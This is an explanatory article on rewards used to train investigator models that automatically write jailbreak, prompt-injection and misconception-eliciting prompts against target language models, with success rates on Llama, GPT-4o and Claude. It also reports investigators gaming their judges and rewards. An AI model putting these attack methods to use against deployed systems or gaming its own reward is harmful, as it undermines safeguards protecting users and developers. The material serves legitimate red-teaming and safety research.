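# Reward signals for training investigator models that elicit behaviors from language models

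## How investigator models are trained and what the reward must measure

An investigator model is a language model trained to write prompts that make a second language model, the target, show a behavior specified in advance, such as stating a common misconception as fact. Researchers train the investigator with reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-reward attempts more likely. Researchers have proposed several rewards, and the choice matters because training pushes the investigator toward whatever the reward measures, which may not be the specified behavior.

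Developers want such prompts because some behaviors they worry about are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can behave safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. Ordinary requests can also set off bad behavior. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of a user who asks for funny course names for a graduation party and gets sexist ones. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior, found through automated searches on six models with publicly available weights. Some appeared nearly every time the researchers repeated the prompt, others in about 1 percent of responses.

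### The training loop

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the loop. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, and much of the research on investigators concerns jailbreaks.) A researcher writes a rubric that describes the behavior and gives criteria for scoring it. The investigator receives the rubric and writes a prompt, which the target answers. A third model, the judge, reads the prompt and the answer and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer meets the rubric. That score is the reward, and the update changes the investigator to raise the average score of its future prompts. The loop then repeats with new prompts.

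Training updates the investigator's weights but not the target's or the judge's, so the reward can rise only if the investigator's prompts change. The judge's mistakes also stay the same, and some of the investigator's thousands of attempts will trigger them.

The investigator can be much smaller than its target, but it needs a reasonable starting point. Burzyński and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter investigator against targets of 31 and 120 billion parameters. When they trained directly against an unmodified target, the investigator often refused to write the prompts and so learned nothing, until they first fine-tuned it lightly to stop refusing. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) prepared the investigator differently. They collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target's responses, and trained the investigator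 to predict the prompt from the response, using a million such pairs in one experiment. The resulting model wrote prompts that were on the right topic but did not reliably elicit the wanted output, so they then trained it with reinforcement learning.

### Where the method came from

The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, both to write questions and as the basis for the target chatbot. A smaller classifier, trained to recognize offensive remarks in dialogue, estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the reward for the question increased with that probability.

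Without any training, the prompt writer produced half a million questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew replies that the classifier labeled offensive. Reinforcement learning raised that share to over 40 percent in the most successful setting, but the questions became very repetitive. In that setting, 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible", because the model kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The setting also had the weakest KL penalty tested, which lowers the reward as the model drifts away from the starting model. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied, and about as good at drawing offensive replies, as those that paid human adversaries had written.

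The repetition follows from the reward, which rewarded each offensive reply separately and gave no credit for finding a second kind of failure. Asking one good question in a thousand variants was therefore close to the best possible strategy. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured success, so the 40 percent figure doesn't show how many of the flagged replies a person would have called offensive. Perez and colleagues advised using a classifier with many false positives only to surface candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

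### Exact strings and described behaviors

Perez and colleagues looked for one broad kind of harm. Later investigator models take the behavior to elicit as an input, so one trained model can handle many requests. Li and colleagues distinguish two forms of request.

In string elicitation, the investigator is given a string y and searches for a prompt x that makes the target as likely as possible to produce y word for word. If y is "over the lazy dog", the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" would work, and so would an instruction to repeat y.

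In rubric elicitation, any response that fits a description counts, whatever its wording. Li and colleagues wrote the description as a question about the response, together with the answer they wanted. To elicit false beliefs, for example, they took common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and asked a judge whether the target's response supported the misconception. The wanted answer was "yes", and the reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to it.

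When the target behavior is a specific string, the researcher feeds the target model the prompt followed by the string and measures how probable the model found each word, so the model doesn't have to generate a response. When the behavior is described by a rubric, the model must respond before there is anything to score. Researchers can also turn a rubric problem into a string problem. Li and colleagues did this by first training a model to write responses that satisfy the rubric, then searching for prompts that lead the target model to those responses.

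### How a reward changes the investigator

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. The log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and it is zero for a certain output and more negative for less likely ones. For example, if a prompt gives every token in a 20-token string a probability of 0.5, the string has a chance of about one in a million and a log-probability of −13.9. If a better prompt raises every token to 0.6, the chance is about one in 27,000 and the log-probability is −10.2. Someone who sampled a few dozen responses to each prompt almost certainly wouldn't see the string, but the log-probabilities clearly show which prompt is closer to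 producing it.

Policy-gradient training is the most common way to update an investigator using rewards. The investigator samples some prompts, and each prompt receives a reward. The update then raises the probability of every token in prompts that scored above a baseline and lowers it in prompts that scored below, in proportion to the difference. This requires gradients only through the investigator's own probabilities, not through the reward, so the target and the judge can both be black boxes. Perez and colleagues used a version in which an additional network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

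Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the investigator on comparisons between prompts. Li and colleagues sampled several prompts for the same string, paired them, and marked as the winner of each pair the prompt that gave the string the higher probability. The DPO update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, while a regularization term keeps the investigator close to a reference model. They repeated this over several rounds, each time with prompts from the latest investigator. The size of the gap in probability does not affect which prompt wins, but a tie provides no preference to train on.

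Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the developers of the DeepSeekMath model introduced, is the method that Burzyński and colleagues used. It does away with the critic. The investigator writes a group of prompts for the same behavior, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each prompt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + δ)

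The small constant δ prevents division by zero or a number close to it (*OR Else*, 2026). Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a prompt receives the same advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Suppose an investigator writes four prompts. Three fail and earn 0, and one succeeds and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. With δ set to 0.1, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.47 and the success gets about +1.41, so the update moves the investigator toward the prompt that worked. If all four prompts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the investigator learns nothing from the group.

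Without the constant δ, the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 would produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Noise of 0.01 in the judge's score could then affect the investigator's training as much as a real success. With δ at 0.1, the prompt that scored 0.01 gets an advantage of only about 0.07.

### Four demands on a reward

A usable reward must track the behavior, even when an investigator optimizes against it. It must also distinguish better prompts from worse ones and be computable with the access the researchers have.

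A reward tracks the behavior if prompts with higher rewards make the behavior more common. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the behavior its elicitation probability. No reward in use measures this probability directly. In the loop that Burzyński and colleagues describe, the target answers each prompt once, so a prompt that works one time in ten gets no reward on nine tries out of ten. The accuracy of the score also depends on the rubric. A reward based on a string has a different problem, since the probability of one wording may be a poor guide to how often the target shows the behavior in other words.

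An investigator learns little when its reward doesn't separate one prompt from another. A target specifically trained to refuse will refuse nearly all of an investigator's early prompts, so they score zero, and Burzyński and colleagues note that the investigator then has little basis for improvement. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the same difficulty in training models on hard reasoning problems, where most attempts are wrong and score zero. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds and the rest score zero, about 94 percent of groups of 64 prompts contain no success and give the investigator nothing to learn from. The same is true of about 77 percent of groups of 256. A log-probability reward can separate prompts even when success is rarer than this. If three prompts give the 20-token string from before a log-probability of −13.9 and a fourth gives it −10.2, the fourth gets an advantage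 of about +1.63, although a researcher would have to sample tens of thousands of responses to see it succeed.

Which of these rewards a researcher can use depends on their access to the target model. A judge needs only the text of a response, which any chatbot provides, and Perez and colleagues designed their method to work without access to the target's internals. A log-probability reward needs the probability that the target assigns to a string the researcher chooses. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this probability, but an interface that returns only text does not provide it.

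The last demand is the hardest to check beforehand, because a reward can be accurate on ordinary prompts and misleading on the prompts that training produces. When Chowdhury and colleagues were building their catalog, their first judge for encouragement of self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. They report that automated searches often exploit such gaps, especially when the behavior is hard to elicit. To close the gaps, they had people label the search results and revised the rubric until the judge agreed with the labels. Rewards based on probability can also be exploited. Some of the investigators that Li and colleagues trained with DPO learned mainly to tell the target to repeat the wanted string, which earns a high reward but reveals little about the target except that it follows instructions.

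Researchers have weighed these demands in three ways. The first rewards the log-probability of a specified output. This distinguishes between prompts long before any of them succeeds, but it requires access to the target's probabilities and a string that fairly represents the behavior. The second, the direct judge reward, scores what the target wrote. It measures the behavior most directly and needs the least access, but it gives long runs of zeros when the behavior is rare. The third, the propensity bound (PRBO), uses responses from a source that shows the behavior more readily and combines a judge's score with a correction based on the target's probabilities. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the nonprofit lab Transluce, presents PRBO as a smoother reward for very rare behaviors. PRBO needs both a judge and the probabilities, so errors in either can mislead the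 investigator.

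## The case for rewarding the probability of a specified output

When the behavior to elicit is an exact string, the log-probability reward directly measures what the researcher wants to know, the chance that the target writes the string after a given prompt. The reward doesn't depend on a judge, so a judge's mistakes can't mislead the investigator.

The log-probability of a specified output also has no sampling noise. Suppose one prompt produces a string 10 percent of the time and another produces it 20 percent of the time. A researcher who only samples responses needs about a hundred from each prompt before the difference reaches two standard errors. The exact log-probability can be computed with a single run of the target model per prompt.

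Because the reward is logarithmic, equal proportional gains in probability get equal credit, whether the target almost never writes the string or often does. Moving a string from one chance in a million to one in 100,000 raises the reward by 2.3, and so does moving it from 1 percent to 10 percent. Two different prompts also almost never give a string the same probability, so a researcher can rank nearly any two prompts.

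### Training on the reward

For a prompt x and a wanted string y, Li and colleagues define the reward as

reward(x, y) = log p(y | x)

where p is the target's probability. The investigator's goal is to make this as high as possible on average over many strings. Earlier methods such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which improves a single prompt by swapping its tokens, start a new search for every string. A trained investigator pays the cost of searching once, during training, and then writes prompts for new strings directly.

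The investigator first learns to predict prompts from the target's responses. Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but training examples are easy to collect because each one takes only one run of the target on an existing prompt. One version used about 110,000 prompt-response pairs built on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and another used about a million built on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations.

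The second step is DPO, with the log-probability reward picking the winner of each pair of prompts. Training maximizes the average of

log σ( β log [p_new(winner | y) ÷ p_ref(winner | y)] − β log [p_new(loser | y) ÷ p_ref(loser | y)] )

Here p_new is the investigator during the update, p_ref is the reference model, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A larger β keeps the investigator closer to the reference. Li and colleagues used the latest investigator as the reference in each new round, so DPO itself did not keep it near its starting point over many rounds. On harmful strings, the reward rose for several rounds but could then fall sharply as the investigator began writing gibberish. They ran 15 rounds and kept the best investigator.

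### The link to Bayesian inference

The same training has a second reading, as an answer to the question of which text most plausibly came before a given output. Bayes's rule gives the answer as a probability distribution over prompts, called the posterior:

p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) ÷ p(y)

The reward measures the likelihood, p(y | x), which is the probability of the output y given the prompt x. The prior, p(x), is the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt as text. The posterior, p(x | y), is proportional to the product of the two. An ordinary sentence might have a prior of 10⁻²⁰ and a jumble of symbols 10⁻⁵⁰. If the sentence produces the output with probability 0.8 and the jumble with probability 0.99, the log-probability reward is higher for the jumble (−0.01 versus −0.22), but the posterior is higher for the sentence by a factor of nearly 10³⁰.

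To train toward the posterior, a researcher adds two terms to the reward, one for fluent prompts and one for varied prompts, and maximizes the average of

log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log q(x | y)

where q is the investigator's own distribution over prompts. This average equals log p(y) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The investigator can't change log p(y), so the average peaks when q matches the posterior. Li and colleagues describe their investigators as emulating this posterior, although in practice they gave the two extra terms smaller weights. If both terms have the weight β, the best possible investigator draws prompts in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x)^(1/β). A small β therefore favors prompts that work over prompts that somebody might plausibly write.

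Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, tested what happens without the prior. They took 371 trivia questions with known answers and searched for ten-token questions that would lead a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to each answer. When they used GCG to maximize the likelihood alone, they often found gibberish prompts that made the answer more probable than the original question did. Adding the prior to GCG's objective didn't fix this when the search began from random tokens, but it came much closer when the search began from a question written by a reverse model, which was trained to predict questions from answers.

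Nando Tezoh and colleagues' own method samples from the posterior instead of looking for its peak. It starts from the reverse model's question, proposes to replace, insert or delete a token, and accepts or rejects each edit with a probability that depends on how the edit changes p(x) × p(y | x). For 329 of the 371 answers, a language model picked this method's question as more plausible than those from three searches with random starts. But in two of the four examples printed in their main comparison, the target model did not give the intended answer. There is a tradeoff between the prior, p(x), and the likelihood, p(y | x), and the log-probability reward includes only the likelihood.

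### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues first used strings that they knew the target could produce. They gave the Llama-3.1 8B base model 64-token passages from web pages and recorded its continuations. The investigator had to find a prompt for each of 4,096 such continuations. After supervised training on a million pairs, it produced prompts that gave the strings an average log-probability of −1.229. One round of DPO on 25,000 other strings raised this to −0.922.

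These are probably averages per token, since the strings run to several sentences. If so, DPO made a typical token about 36 percent more likely, which would make a 50-token string several million times more likely. Li and colleagues set out to match the passages that had originally produced the strings, but they give no score for those passages here. The result therefore shows that training raised the reward, but not how close the investigator came to the original passages.

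The second test used the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B and 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, a collection of target strings for jailbreak research. It was harder because a chat model should not write these strings. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each string, and Li and colleagues kept the prompt that gave the string the highest log-probability. An attempt succeeded only if the chat model wrote the string exactly. The success rate was 2.6 percent with supervised training alone, and DPO raised it to 98.8 percent. An investigator with 1 billion parameters reached 100 percent after ten rounds.

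This result is the best evidence for the reward. The supervised investigator had been trained on ordinary responses, few of which resembled the harmful strings, whereas the log-probability reward could guide it on any string. The score is weaker evidence of how well the investigator would handle unfamiliar strings, because Li and colleagues trained it on 5,000 examples that a language model had written by imitating items from the test set.

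Li and colleagues also tested 50 harmful behaviors, choosing a compliant opening line as the specified output for each. Because a target model can write that line and then add nothing harmful, they combined the line's log-probability with a judge's harmfulness score in the reward. With the best of 25 prompts, success rose from 42 percent after supervised training to 100 percent after DPO, though a second set of results in the paper gives 98 percent. A GPT-4 grader judged success, and they warn that it produces some false positives.

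They then tried the prompts on models that the investigator had not been trained against. The last column of the table shows results for a second investigator, whose supervised data came from UltraChat instead of WildChat.

| Model receiving the prompts | Harmful strings | Harmful behaviors | Harmful behaviors, UltraChat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (trained against) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
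| Llama-3.3 70B-Turbo | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The prompts worked well on a larger model from the same family but much less well on the closed models, where most of the limited success disappeared with the UltraChat version. WildChat may contain jailbreaks that people wrote, as Li and colleagues note, so the investigator may have learned some of its transferable strategies from that data rather than from the reward. All of these models date from 2024 and newer generations have replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current systems would respond.

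### From strings to rubrics

For behaviors with no fixed wording, Li and colleagues used two stages. The first stage trains a model to write a response that satisfies the rubric, and rewards the model with the log probability that a judge, called the verifier, gives to the wanted answer. In the second stage, that response becomes the string y, and the investigator looks for a prompt that makes it likely.

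A short inequality shows why this can work. The chance that a prompt leads to an acceptable response is a sum over every response the target might write, each counted by its probability and by the verifier's probability of accepting it. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

P(accepted | x) ≥ P(verifier accepts y) × p(y | x)

The first stage raises the first factor on the right-hand side, and the second stage raises the second. But the right-hand side includes only one wording of the behavior, so a prompt could elicit the behavior every time, in many different wordings, and still score badly on the one the first stage chose.

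The gains from DPO were much smaller here than on harmful strings. The supervised investigators succeeded within 25 attempts on 81.7 percent of 3,600 rubrics describing common misconceptions, and DPO raised this to 83.7 percent. On 3,804 rubrics about disordered behavior, which Li and colleagues drew from a psychiatric manual, success rose from 75.5 to 80.6 percent. The supervised investigators already succeeded on most rubrics, perhaps because fairly ordinary prompts can lead a model to repeat a misconception or play a troubled character. The reward can raise the success rate more when the supervised investigator rarely succeeds.

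Li and colleagues also tried the obvious shortcut, which is to skip the intermediate response and train the prompt writer directly on the verifier's score. They compared the two approaches on rubrics about ordinary conversations. The prompts came from UltraChat, the target answered them, GPT-4o mini wrote a question about each answer, and the target supplied the wanted reply to that question. The average verifier scores, where higher is better, were:

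| Source of the prompts | Verifier score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.13 |
| DPO directly on the verifier's score | −1.13 |
| Two-stage DPO | −0.70 |
| Original UltraChat prompts | −0.77 |

Training directly on the verifier's score gave no improvement over supervised training, while training toward a specific response gave an improvement of 0.43. This supports the idea that an investigator learns more easily from a target string than from a score on the finished response.

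The comparison is narrow, however. Li and colleagues report no error bars, and they tested one training method on one kind of rubric. The rubrics describe things the target had just said in response to ordinary prompts, so the test doesn't cover behaviors that are rare or that the target has learned to refuse. The two-stage system also trains two models instead of one, and the extra training may explain some of its advantage. Burzyński and colleagues later trained investigators directly on a judge's score with GRPO, and several worked, so the failure of the direct version here doesn't show that training on a judge's score fails in general.

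Beating the original prompts is also less impressive than it sounds. The UltraChat prompts weren't written to elicit a particular answer, whereas the two-stage system had the answer the verifier checked for and could steer toward it.

### Access and a text chosen in advance

One drawback of this reward is that it requires the target's probabilities, which usually means having the model's weights. Training against an open model and reusing the prompts on a closed one only partly avoids the problem, because transfer rates are low.

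The researcher must also choose the text before training begins. One prompt might make a target state a misconception every time, but in 10,000 equally likely wordings, each with a log-probability of −9.2. Another might produce the specified wording half the time and a correct answer the other half, for a score of −0.7. The second prompt earns far more reward although it elicits the misconception half as often. The two-stage method automates the choice of text but still requires particular wordings.

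### Finding prompts without reinforcement learning

Several groups have avoided the first drawback by working backward from the response instead of using a reward. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) defines the general problem as recovering a hidden prompt from what an outsider can observe, such as the model's output or its next-token probabilities. One way to do this is to train a model that predicts text in reverse. *LEDOM* (2025) describes reverse models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens of text to predict each token from those that follow it.

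A reverse model trained on general text doesn't capture how a particular target responds. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, built one that does. They had the target continue from every token in its vocabulary, reversed the resulting text, and trained a new model from scratch on that text alone. They then fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with the target's responses. For the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the reverse model recovered about 65 of 100 test prompts word for word, given one response to each. With Llama-2 7B as the target, it recovered 17 percent word for word, although the recovered prompts stayed close to the originals in meaning.

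These tests resemble the supervised half of Li and colleagues' method. The task is to recover the prompt behind a response that the target did write, which a reverse model can learn from examples. Investigators often have to find prompts for text that the target has never written, and supervised training alone succeeded at this for 2.6 percent of the harmful strings. The *PTP* results don't show how a reverse model would do on that task.

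*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) addresses this harder case. A diffusion language model fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so it can hold a response y fixed and fill in a prompt x that would fit before it. It samples from its own estimate of p(x | y), without access to the target. If a fraction α of its prompts work on the target, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − α)^N. With α at one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 2,000 prompts works is about 86 percent.

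The experiments used 2,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors. At least one prompt worked for every behavior on three ordinary open models, and for 88 to 100 percent of behaviors on three models with extra training against such attacks. With 100 prompts per behavior, the success rate on ChatGPT-5 was 53 percent. A judge decided which responses were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in a thousand, 2,000 attempts would produce at least one false success for about 86 percent of behaviors. These rates therefore can't be compared with Li and colleagues' results on exact strings, where a false success was impossible.

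This kind of sampling requires neither access to the target's probabilities nor a costly training run. It still needs a response to hold fixed, which the benchmark supplied for each behavior. *PTP* and *BayesPrompt* also start from a given text.

More recent methods for training investigators no longer use a fixed target text. Burzyński and colleagues (October 2026) use a judge's score of whatever the target model writes as the reward. They compare their method with PRBO, which uses the target's log-probabilities only as a correction.

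## The case for rewarding a judge's score of the response

The direct judge reward scores the response that the target wrote. The researcher doesn't have to pick a text in advance, so a response earns credit for showing the behavior in any wording. In the previous section's example, the log-probability reward was higher for a prompt that elicits a misconception half the time, in one chosen wording, than for a prompt that elicits it every time in many wordings. A judge that recognizes the misconception corrects this ranking, because it gives the second prompt a score of 1 on every try and the first an average of 0.5.

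The average score of a prompt x is a sum over every response y that the target might write:

average score(x) = Σ p(y | x) × S(x, y)

Here p(y | x) is the target's probability of writing y, and S(x, y) is the judge's score. If the judge gives 1 to every response that shows the behavior and 0 to every other response, this average is exactly the prompt's elicitation probability. The probability of one wording is only a lower bound on it. A single score is noisy, but the noise doesn't systematically favor any prompt, and it averages out over many attempts.

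This reward also requires only text from the target, so researchers can train an investigator against a closed model through an ordinary API. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained investigators against GPT-4.1 and also used it as the judge. They chose a fairly strong target because it led to prompts that worked better on models not used in training.

### Kinds of scorer

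Several kinds of scorer can supply this reward, and they return different numbers.

A classifier learns from labeled examples to recognize one broad kind of content and returns the probability that a text contains it. Classifiers are usually small and fast, which helps when training requires many thousands of scores. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) compared four safety classifiers before choosing one for the reward in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. On one benchmark, the classifier they chose caught 98 percent of the harmful requests but flagged 27 percent of the harmless ones. Those rates are for requests, but the reward depends on the target's replies, so the error rates during training may have been different.

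A language model can instead rate a response on a scale that the researcher defines in words, such as the 0-to-100 scale Burzyński and colleagues use. This method works for any behavior the researcher can describe and requires no labeled examples.

The researcher can also ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the response and use the probability it gives to "yes". Li and colleagues used the logarithm of this probability. The probability can distinguish between responses that would get the same answer. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 for one response and 0.10 for another, it would answer "no" to both, but the second response still gets more reward. This method needs token probabilities only from the judge, so the target can remain a black box.

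When a rubric has several criteria, the judge scores each one separately, and the reward is the sum of the scores, perhaps with some criteria weighted more than others.

Ordinary code can score some behaviors. A program can check whether a reply contains a certain phrase, or whether the software packages it imports exist. The open-source testing tool garak includes many such checks, called detectors. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) write that these detectors are accurate about what they check for but miss other forms of the same behavior. When they read replies that one detector had marked as failures, they found that many did contain code, some of it in programming languages that the detector's patterns didn't cover.

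### Partial credit

A rubric with several criteria can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, while a yes-or-no verdict treats them alike. For example, suppose the specified behavior is endorsing the misconception that people use only 10 percent of their brains. In attempt A, the target corrects the misconception. In attempt B, it repeats the misconception and gives a reason for it, but adds that it isn't sure.

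| Criterion | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the claim | 1 | 1 |
| States the misconception | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a reason to believe it | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves out the correct fact | 0 | 1 |
| Expresses no doubt about it | 0 | 0 |
| Bases advice on it | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that in a group of four prompts, three lead to attempts like A and one to an attempt like B. Under the yes-or-no verdict, all four score zero and the investigator learns nothing. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67. GRPO, with the constant δ at 0.1 as before, gives B's prompt an advantage of about +1.18 and each of the others about −0.39. The investigator becomes more likely to write the more promising prompt, although no prompt has succeeded yet.

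*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes the same argument for a different task, training a model to rewrite questions for a search system. Its judge uses four weighted criteria, so near misses receive different scores that the model can learn from.

Partial credit can also rank prompts in the wrong order. A prompt that meets four of the six criteria every time averages 0.67 without ever eliciting the full behavior. A prompt that elicits the full behavior half the time, and otherwise meets no criteria, averages 0.5. Adding a bonus for meeting every criterion can fix this. With a bonus of 1, the second prompt averages 1.0 and ranks above the first.

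Multiplying the criteria's scores is another way to keep an investigator from satisfying only the easy ones. If a response scores 0.9 on one criterion and 0.1 on another, the average is 0.5 but the product is only 0.09. Bullwinkel and colleagues multiply scores, so a response must be on topic and either harmful or detailed to earn much reward. But a single zero makes the product zero, which removes much of the partial credit.

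Burzyński and colleagues wrote strict criteria for their 0-to-100 score. A response gets no points for merely not refusing or for discussing the subject in general terms, and it scores higher the more concrete it is. They train on the graded score but count an attempt as a success only when it scores 100, which requires meeting every criterion. Responses that fall short of 100 can therefore guide the training without inflating the reported results. They took their test behaviors from a September 2025 study by Transluce, whose response judge also gave partial credit.

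### A separate question for each behavior

Perez and colleagues (2022) trained their investigators using one classifier for one kind of harm. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave each behavior its own reward. They had a language model write a long list of goals and a criterion for each goal, which became a yes-or-no question for the judge. For example, one harmless goal was to make the target encourage daily exercise, and the question was whether the text did so. They call these questions rule-based rewards, although a language model, not a fixed rule, answers them.

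Beutel and colleagues first applied the method to indirect prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, gets a model to do something its user didn't ask for. No general classifier can score this, because the same reply may be right for one user's request and wrong for another's. The reward therefore measured success only by the judge's probability of "yes". With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, they trained on 4,664 examples with injections in web pages and tested on 1,102 with injections in the output of software tools. Before training, 2 percent of prompts succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised this to 32 percent, and to 42 percent in a version that rewarded the investigator for making several different attempts at each goal. The reward and the test used the same kind of generated question, so some of the gain may come from prompts that exploit the judge.

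In their second task, Beutel and colleagues trained the investigator to get the target to produce unsafe text. The reward for success was the average of the judge's probability of "yes" for the particular goal and a general moderation classifier's score. They then measured success with each scorer separately.

| Scores in the reward | Success by the classifier | Success by the goal's question |
|---|---|---|
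| Classifier only | 96% | 0% |
| Classifier and question | 89% | 15% |
| Classifier and question, several varied attempts | 79–86% | 3% |

The investigators learned to elicit text that the classifier flagged and mostly ignored the question of whether it matched the goal. They could earn half of the available reward this way through off-target credit, which is reward for a response that is undesirable in some way but doesn't show the specified behavior. If the reward had been the product of the classifier and question scores, ignoring the question would have earned almost nothing. Beutel and colleagues did multiply the success score by the other parts of their reward, such as the one for variety, because they found that this kept the investigator from neglecting any one part. They note that multiplying these two scores as well would have changed how the investigator learned.

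Together, the two tasks support using a specific question as the only measure of success. The prompt injection experiments used no classifier alongside the question, and the investigators learned to satisfy it. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the target model is now several generations old.

### Judging a whole conversation

A judge can also score a conversation in which the investigator adapts each message to the target's last reply, because the judge can check every reply. A log-probability reward would be awkward here because the researcher would have to choose both a final text and the point in the conversation where it should appear.

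Guo and colleagues built DialTree, a system for conversations of up to five turns. At each turn the investigator writes several alternative messages, and each one starts a new branch of the conversation. The system drops branches in which the investigator breaks the required format or drifts off topic. At the end, each surviving conversation earns a reward of 1 if the safety classifier's score, which is a probability, passed 0.5 for any exchange, and 0 otherwise. A conversation whose highest score is 0.49 earns the same reward as one whose highest score is 0.01.

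The investigator had 8 billion parameters and trained against a target with only 1 billion. The test covered twelve other models and 200 harmful goals, with one conversation for each goal. A different judge, GPT-4o, rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. The attack success rate averaged 81.5 percent and ranged from 53.5 to 90 percent. Before reinforcement learning, when the investigator had trained only on example conversations, the average was about 37 percent.

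Using GPT-4o as a separate judge makes this better evidence than a test with the classifier that supplied the reward. The investigator could have learned to exploit that classifier's errors, but this would raise the reported rate only if the same tricks worked on GPT-4o. Guo and two co-authors also rated 132 exchanges. Their ratings agreed with GPT-4o's with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

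Branching helps show which messages affected the reward, which the reward alone does not. Plain GRPO compares separate conversations, which may differ from the first message on. Branches share an opening, so a difference in reward points to the messages after the split. In a smaller experiment on ten models, Guo and colleagues found average success rates of about 77 percent with branching and 69 percent without it.

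Success increased as the limit on conversation length rose from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suggest that a single reward at the end becomes too sparse and delayed in long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead score every reply and treat each turn as its own training example, so the investigator learns which message worked. But a message that draws a refusal then gets almost no reward, even if it helped a later message succeed, whereas a reward for the whole conversation gives it credit.

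### One investigator for many goals

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted an investigator that could accept any goal in plain language, including goals for which nobody had built a reliable scorer. Safety classifiers cover offensive or criminal content fairly well, but their training data contains few examples of problems such as code that imports nonexistent packages. The team therefore had a large model, Qwen3-235B, write a rubric for each training goal. Each rubric consists of five yes-or-no questions about the target's response, worded so that "yes" means the behavior occurred. The team also tried rubrics from two other large models, and all three sets agreed with garak's detectors about equally well on past data.

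The investigator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on 15 goals with GRPO. For each goal, Qwen3-235B also supplied many specific examples and approaches, which the team combined into about 36,000 different inputs for the investigator. A judge applied the rubric to the target's response, and the reward had three levels:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The investigator's output doesn't contain a readable prompt | −0.2 |
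| The prompt is readable but fails | 0 |
| The prompt succeeds | 1 |

The five questions thus produce a single verdict, with no partial credit. The investigator learns to follow the format from the lowest level of reward, even when no prompt succeeds.

The team also tried rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 for the same outcomes. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, and −0.2, 0 and 1 are equivalent to 0, 0.2 and 1.2. The two schemes therefore differ only in how much higher the reward is for success than for failure. The scheme with the larger gap (−0.2, 0 and 1) did better in validation, although early experiments on single goals had shown little difference.

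The judge was either a fixed small model, Qwen3-8B, or the target itself. The target was generally the more effective judge, and the investigator with the best validation score was trained with Gemma-3-12B as both target and judge. Using the target is also convenient because it requires no additional model. But the target's advantage as a judge may simply reflect its larger size rather than any special ability to recognize its own misbehavior. Of the three training targets, Qwen3-8B was the same model as the fixed judge, and the other two, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B, were larger. A fair test would compare the target with a separate judge of similar ability.

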